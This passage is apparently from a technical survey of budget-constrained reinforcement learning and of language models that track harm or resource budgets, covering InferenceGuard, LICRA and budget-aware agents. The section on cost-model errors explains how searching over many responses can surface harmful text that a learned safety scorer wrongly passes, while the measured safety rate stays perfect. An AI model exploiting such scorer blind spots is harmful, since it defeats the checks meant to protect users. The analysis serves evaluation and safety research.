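Mguni and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has a Bellman equation and that value iteration converges to its solution. They also say that LICRA keeps to the budget almost surely, but this doesn't follow when the penalty is finite, for the same reasons as in Sauté RL. This is simple to fix for interventions, because doing nothing is always possible and uses no budget, so the minimal budget is zero in every state. If the program disables the option to act when $z = 0$, no trajectory can exceed the budget, even during training.

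Most of the LICRA experiments subtract the cost of acting from the reward and have no budget. One exception is a driving task in which the car uses fuel in proportion to how hard it accelerates or brakes, and receives a large negative reward if it runs out. Most of the other methods learned nothing on this task. CPO matched LICRA in some training runs, but it improved more slowly and less consistently.

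Mguni and colleagues' explanation is that the other agents run out of fuel before they can explore, whereas LICRA can explore by doing nothing. This is plausible because an untrained agent that acts on half of all steps uses up five interventions in about ten steps, and for the rest of the episode learns little except that it is being penalised. However, the test doesn't separate the benefit of the two-part policy from that of tracking the fuel, and it doesn't change the fuel budget after training.

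### Budgets that training covers poorly

A policy can also receive the original budget as a fixed input that doesn't fall during the episode. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for average-cost constraints. They collect data at $N$ budgets spaced evenly over an interval and assume that the value function splits into two factors,

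$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top w(d),$$

where $\psi$ describes the state and action, and the weights $w$ are roughly a polynomial in the budget $d$. Under these assumptions, they bound the error at budgets the agent never trained on, and the bound shrinks as $N$ grows. It applies only inside the interval. A polynomial that fits well between 20 and 60 can be far off at 80, so the theorem gives no support for raising the budget beyond the training range.

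A very low budget can be hard to meet even for a policy trained only for that budget. *OmniPiano* (2026) trains CPO and another constrained method, CUP, on its set of simulated piano-playing tasks, with separate training at each of four limits on the power that the robot hands use (4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144). At the strictest limit, both methods still had a mean cost above the limit after 5 million steps. If a shared policy fails at its lowest budgets, sharing may therefore not be the cause, and a fair test needs to compare it with policies trained separately at those budgets.

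Several recent methods learn from recorded data and adapt to a cost limit chosen at deployment. CAPS, from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), switches between policies that favour reward and policies that favour low cost. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that choosing actions one at a time makes the cost of a whole trajectory hard to control. Its diffusion-based planner met the cost limit on 36 of 38 tasks. However, methods that choose actions one at a time can still stay within the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar's budget-conditioned reachability method does so, and its mean cost was within the limit on two button-pressing and two circling tasks. An older method, CDT, exceeded the limit on three of those four tasks.

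Scores for such methods depend on which limits the test includes. On one button-pressing task, the CAPS paper reports that CDT's mean cost is 2.99 times the limit, while Brahmanage and Kumar report 1.68 times the limit. Both report a reward of 0.53. A different choice of limits could explain the gap in cost. A policy that responds only weakly to its budget exceeds strict limits by the most, so including generous limits in the test lowers its average.

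Other work trains a policy to adapt to a new task as well as a new budget by reading a record of its earlier episodes, without any change to its weights. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such a policy with a separate constraint for each episode, because a single multiplier would also penalise episodes that are already within budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Safe AD with A-Lag, which adjusts a multiplier after every episode, and measures how often episodes exceed the budget and by how much. Both methods exceeded the budget in some episodes in all five environments. The average excess, counting episodes within budget as zero, was between 0.60 and 5.84 for Safe AD and between 0.39 and 3.99 for A-Lag.

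The same results show why mean cost is a poor measure of adaptation. In one environment, A-Lag's mean cost was 26% lower than Safe AD's (4.08 against 5.55), but its average excess was slightly higher (2.23 against 2.17).

Having several constraints makes all of this harder. Sauté RL adds only one state variable per constraint, but the agent must learn to handle a much larger range of situations. If training draws each starting budget independently and uniformly, a given budget falls in the lowest tenth of its range in one episode out of 10, while three budgets all do so in only one out of 1,000. Some combinations of budgets may also be impossible to meet, and then the agent receives penalties whatever it does. In a budgeted MDP, a policy with $k$ budgets may have to mix $k+1$ options instead of two, and a grid with 20 levels for each next budget has $20^k$ combinations.

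## Language models that track a budget

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token. For an agent that uses tools, an action can be a whole message or tool call, and the tool's output becomes part of the text.

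The text so far, together with the starting budget and a fixed rule for scoring costs, determines a language model's remaining budget $z$, whereas a robot's position doesn't reveal its past costs. In principle, then, observing $z$ gives the language model no new information. In practice, it may spare the model a calculation that it does badly, such as counting its own tokens.

The budget can limit harm or resource use. Harm has to be judged, usually by another neural network called a cost model, which can be wrong. A program can measure resource use exactly by counting tokens or tool calls.

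### Searching for a response within a harm budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, apply Sauté RL's construction to harmful text. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its possible responses. An earlier version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), sets out the theory and experiments. A cost model scores the response as it grows, and these scores reduce a safety budget of 10. In terms of reward, a complete response of $T$ tokens has the score

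$$E = \begin{cases} \gamma^T R & \text{if } z_T > 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_T \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is a reward model's rating of how helpful the response is.

This score does little for a method that looks only one token ahead. Ji and colleagues tried adding the remaining budget to two such methods, ARGS and RE-Control, and found that this was ineffective. The budget has no influence until it runs out, and by then the method can't recover, like the robot in the one-way corridor.

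InferenceGuard therefore works in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 128 possible continuations, scores them, keeps the best quarter and extends them. If no continuation is within budget, it samples again, avoiding the tokens that the failed attempts used at the same positions. After two rounds, it continues with the best candidates it has, even if all of them are over budget.

An optional critic helps score unfinished responses. Its inputs are $z$ and the language model's internal activations, which Ji and colleagues call the latent space. One output estimates the probability that the finished response will be within budget, and the other predicts its discounted reward. If the probability is above 0.5, the score is the predicted reward; otherwise it is $-n$. The critic is trained on five base-model responses to each training prompt. Its two training targets don't include $n$, so users can change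 the penalty without retraining the critic.

The critic predicts how the base model would finish a response, not how the search would. It may reject a promising start because the base model usually continues it badly, even if a safe ending exists. The threshold also hides differences in risk. If two unfinished responses have the same predicted reward, one with a 45% risk of going over budget gets the same score as one with no risk.

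### The guarantee and the measured results

Ji and colleagues prove versions of the Sauté theorems for a finite set of tokens and for policies that act on the model's activations. The almost-sure guarantee again applies only to an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty. The theorem behind this guarantee takes the cost model's scores as given, whether or not they are accurate.

Checking the remaining budget at each step also relies on costs being nonnegative. But many of the mean costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so a response that is over budget partway through might still finish within budget.

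The experiments use prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing safety, with two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver, which does. Best-of-N writes $N$ complete responses and picks the one with the highest score, while beam search selects among partial responses. The Lagrangian versions score responses by reward minus 5 times the cost. The table shows results with 200 samples for best-of-N and 128 for beam search and InferenceGuard. Each entry gives the mean reward, then the share of responses within budget.

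| Method | Alpaca | Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.15, 29.5% | 5.83, 75.9% |
| Best-of-N, Lagrangian score | 5.25, 54.2% | 6.61, 85.8% |
| Best-of-N, budget score | 7.51, 60.1% | 9.01, 97.8% |
| Beam search, Lagrangian score | 6.58, 50.2% | 8.63, 87.4% |
| Beam search, budget score | 8.29, 58.9% | 10.31, 97.4% |
| ARGS, guided by the cost model | 0.19, 81.6% | 0.01, 98.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08, 88.1% | 10.26, 99.7% |
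| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81, 91.0% | 10.27, 100% |

The clearest evidence for the budget score comes from best-of-N and beam search, where only the scoring rule changes. Replacing the Lagrangian score with the budget score raised both reward and safety in all four comparisons. This makes sense because the Lagrangian score keeps giving up reward to make responses safer even when they are already within budget. However, Ji and colleagues mostly used a single fixed multiplier, so a better choice might narrow the gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticises such manually tuned penalties and proposes a Lagrangian framework for imposing explicit constraints on a model with fixed weights.

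On Alpaca, InferenceGuard without the critic kept 88.1% of responses within budget, compared with 58.9% for beam search with the budget score. Most of this improvement probably comes from sampling again after a failure. InferenceGuard without the critic also had a lower mean reward than beam search (7.08 compared with 8.29) and took longer per response (65 seconds compared with 39). The base model took about 1 second.

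Even with the critic, 9% of Alpaca's responses were over budget, so the practical search doesn't achieve the theorem's guarantee. If the cost model can score the finished response, the program can solve this simply by replacing any over-budget response with a fixed refusal, provided that the refusal itself is within budget.

The reported costs are also hard to reconcile. Over 70% of the base Alpaca model's responses have a cost above 10, yet its mean cost is 1.33. If both figures used the same measure of cost, the remaining responses would need a mean cost below −19. The safety rate may use the sum of scores along a response, and the mean cost a single score for the whole text. Summing positive scores also penalises longer responses, which fits Ji and colleagues' observation that ARGS stayed within budget mostly by giving very short answers.

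### When the cost model is wrong

Let $C$ be the true harm of a response and $\hat C$ the cost model's estimate. A policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint has $\mathbb{P}(\hat C \le d) = 1$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) = \mathbb{P}(C > d \text{ and } \hat C \le d).$$

The policy could still produce a harmful response that the cost model misses, so Ji and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to the given cost model. If the cost model never underestimated the true harm by more than $e$, a budget of $d - e$ would guarantee that the true harm stays within $d$. But a learned cost model doesn't normally have an error bound that holds for every possible text.

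A low average error in the cost model isn't enough, because a search over many responses can find the errors. Suppose 80% of a model's responses to some type of prompt are harmful, and the cost model wrongly passes 2% of those, along with every harmless response. Then 1.6% of all samples are harmful but pass. Picking a passing response at random would give a harmful one about 7% of the time. But among 128 independent samples, there is an 87% chance that at least one is harmful and passes. If the reward model scores such responses highest, perhaps because they do what the user asked, best-of-N returns a harmful response to 87% of these prompts, even though its measured safety rate is still 100%.

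InferenceGuard's results can't show how often this happens, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure safety. Human raters or a separately trained cost model would provide a more independent test.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines guardrail classifiers, a related type of network that companies use to screen for harmful behaviour. It notes that good test results give no formal guarantee, and that "harmful behavior" is hard to specify precisely enough to prove anything about it. Its formal checks, which analyse the classifiers' internal representations instead of raw text, revealed safety vulnerabilities. These findings are a reason not to assume that InferenceGuard's cost model makes no errors, although they don't measure its error rate.

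### Budgets that a program can count

A program can enforce a resource budget by stopping the agent before it exceeds the limit, whatever the agent has learned. Training is then needed only to make the agent finish its task before the budget runs out.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train language models to do this. The starting budget $B_0$ appears in the prompt, and every later observation includes the remaining budget, which follows

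$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t).$$

The cost $\kappa(a_t)$ of a turn is 1 for a step budget, the number of tokens generated for a token budget, or the number of API calls (requests to other programs) for a call budget. Costs are not discounted, so the balance needs no rescaling. Each policy handles a single resource, at many different budgets.

The reward depends on whether the task succeeds ($R = 1$) or fails ($R = 0$), and on the share of the budget spent, $c = C/B_0$. Lamb and colleagues compare ten ways to combine the two. In the table, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $(x)^+$ is again the positive part of $x$, and $m = \tfrac12\min(1, (c-1)^+)$ penalizes the amount overspent. The last column shows each method's gap to the best one in the percentage of tasks solved within budget, in percentage points, averaged over budgets and eight experiments.

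| Method | Reward | Success at $c = 1.5$ | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $R - m - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}[c>1]$ | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | $R\,\mathbf{1}[c \le 1]$ | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2(c-1)^+)$ | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2(c-1)^+}$ | 0.37 | 4.32 |
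| Gate-Neg | $R\,\mathbf{1}[c \le 1] - \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | $R - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}[c>1]$ | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | $R$, with a cutoff at the budget | Impossible | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | $R - m$ | 0.75 | 14.01 |

$\Lambda_b$ is a Lagrange multiplier, learned separately for each training budget. It rises when more than 5% of episodes at that budget overspend, so rare overspending at generous budgets can't make up for frequent overspending at tight ones. Lamb and colleagues cap it at 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual, so it may be too small to bring overspending down to the 5% target.

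The learning algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It runs eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all eight fail and overspend, Gate and Rate give every attempt the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group. Dual can still favour the attempts that overspent less. But penalising the size of the overspend is not enough by itself. Under Linear-Mag, a successful attempt earns at least 0.5 however much it overspends, which may explain why that method did worst.

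Trunc did worse than Gate, although both reward only success within budget. Gate lets an attempt continue past its budget during training, so the agent can learn from what happens afterward. Exceeding the budget is acceptable when it only means extra tokens in a simulation, but not when the agent could do real damage.

Gate-Neg is the only one of these rewards that makes overspending worse than failing within budget. Without a cutoff, it generally led to the highest share of episodes within budget, but it solved fewer tasks than Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes hesitant near the limit. No method stayed within budget in every episode across all settings, and Lamb and colleagues recommend a cutoff where the budget is strict.

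Small differences in the last column mean little, since most methods had only one training run per setting. When Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag three times in one setting, its results differed by about 10 percentage points at intermediate budgets.

### AppWorld, ASTRA and unfamiliar budgets

The main training environment is AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. Lamb and colleagues trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5. They measured the resource use of an agent trained only on task success, then set six training budgets per resource at values from the 1st to the 90th percentile. For the larger model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

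Before this training, both models received the same budget information but used it badly. With 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of the test tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone improved these results, but the agents still often overspent. The better budget-based rewards improved success within budget and compliance. As in the junction example, seeing the budget wasn't enough without a suitable training objective. Lamb and colleagues didn't test a budget-based reward for an agent that can't see its budget.

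A step can contain several API calls, and the prompt advises the agent to combine them. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also combined more calls when the budget was smaller, making about 1.9 per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget, despite the same advice.

The improvements also held for budgets between the training values and, for steps and API calls, for budgets outside the training range. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success kept rising as the budget increased beyond 29 steps, the largest in its training. Results for token budgets cover only new values inside the training range.

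Lamb and colleagues also ran the AppWorld agents, without further training, on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The tasks were new, and the budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps, whereas the lowest step budget in training was 10. The better budget-trained agents generally solved more tasks within budget, and stayed within budget more often, than the untrained models and the agents trained only on task success. However, Lamb and colleagues gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, so the trained agents had already used it.

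### Keeping count without a display

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also puts the budget in the prompt, as the maximum number of turns, the number completed and the number left. An agent that runs out of turns without success gets no reward. One of the learning algorithms, GiGPO, compares actions the agent took in the same situation in different attempts. The paper treats two situations as the same only if the environment's state and the remaining budget both match, as in an augmented MDP.

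In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead stop showing the agent its running count partway through training. Their agent, AnySearch, answers questions with a limited number of searches. At first it sees how many searches it has used and how many remain, while its budget falls from 5 to 1. Later it sees only the total at the start and has to keep count itself. Training then concentrates on the budgets where it is least accurate. The agent can't search once its budget is gone but can still answer, so it can never exceed the budget.

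A correct answer earns a bonus that grows with the unspent share of the budget. Sun and colleagues scale this bonus by the share of attempts at the question that were correct, to keep the agent from saving searches on hard questions. With a budget of 5, AnySearch with a 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. BATS, which shows the model its remaining budget but doesn't train the model, reached 22.7%.

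On Bamboogle, one of the seven benchmarks, AnySearch's accuracy rose from about 40% with a budget of 5 searches to 42% with 8, a larger budget than it ever had in training. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the difference is two or three answers. Keeping count is fairly easy in this task because each search is visible in the text and there are at most eight. Keeping count of several thousand tokens would be much harder without a display of the remaining budget.
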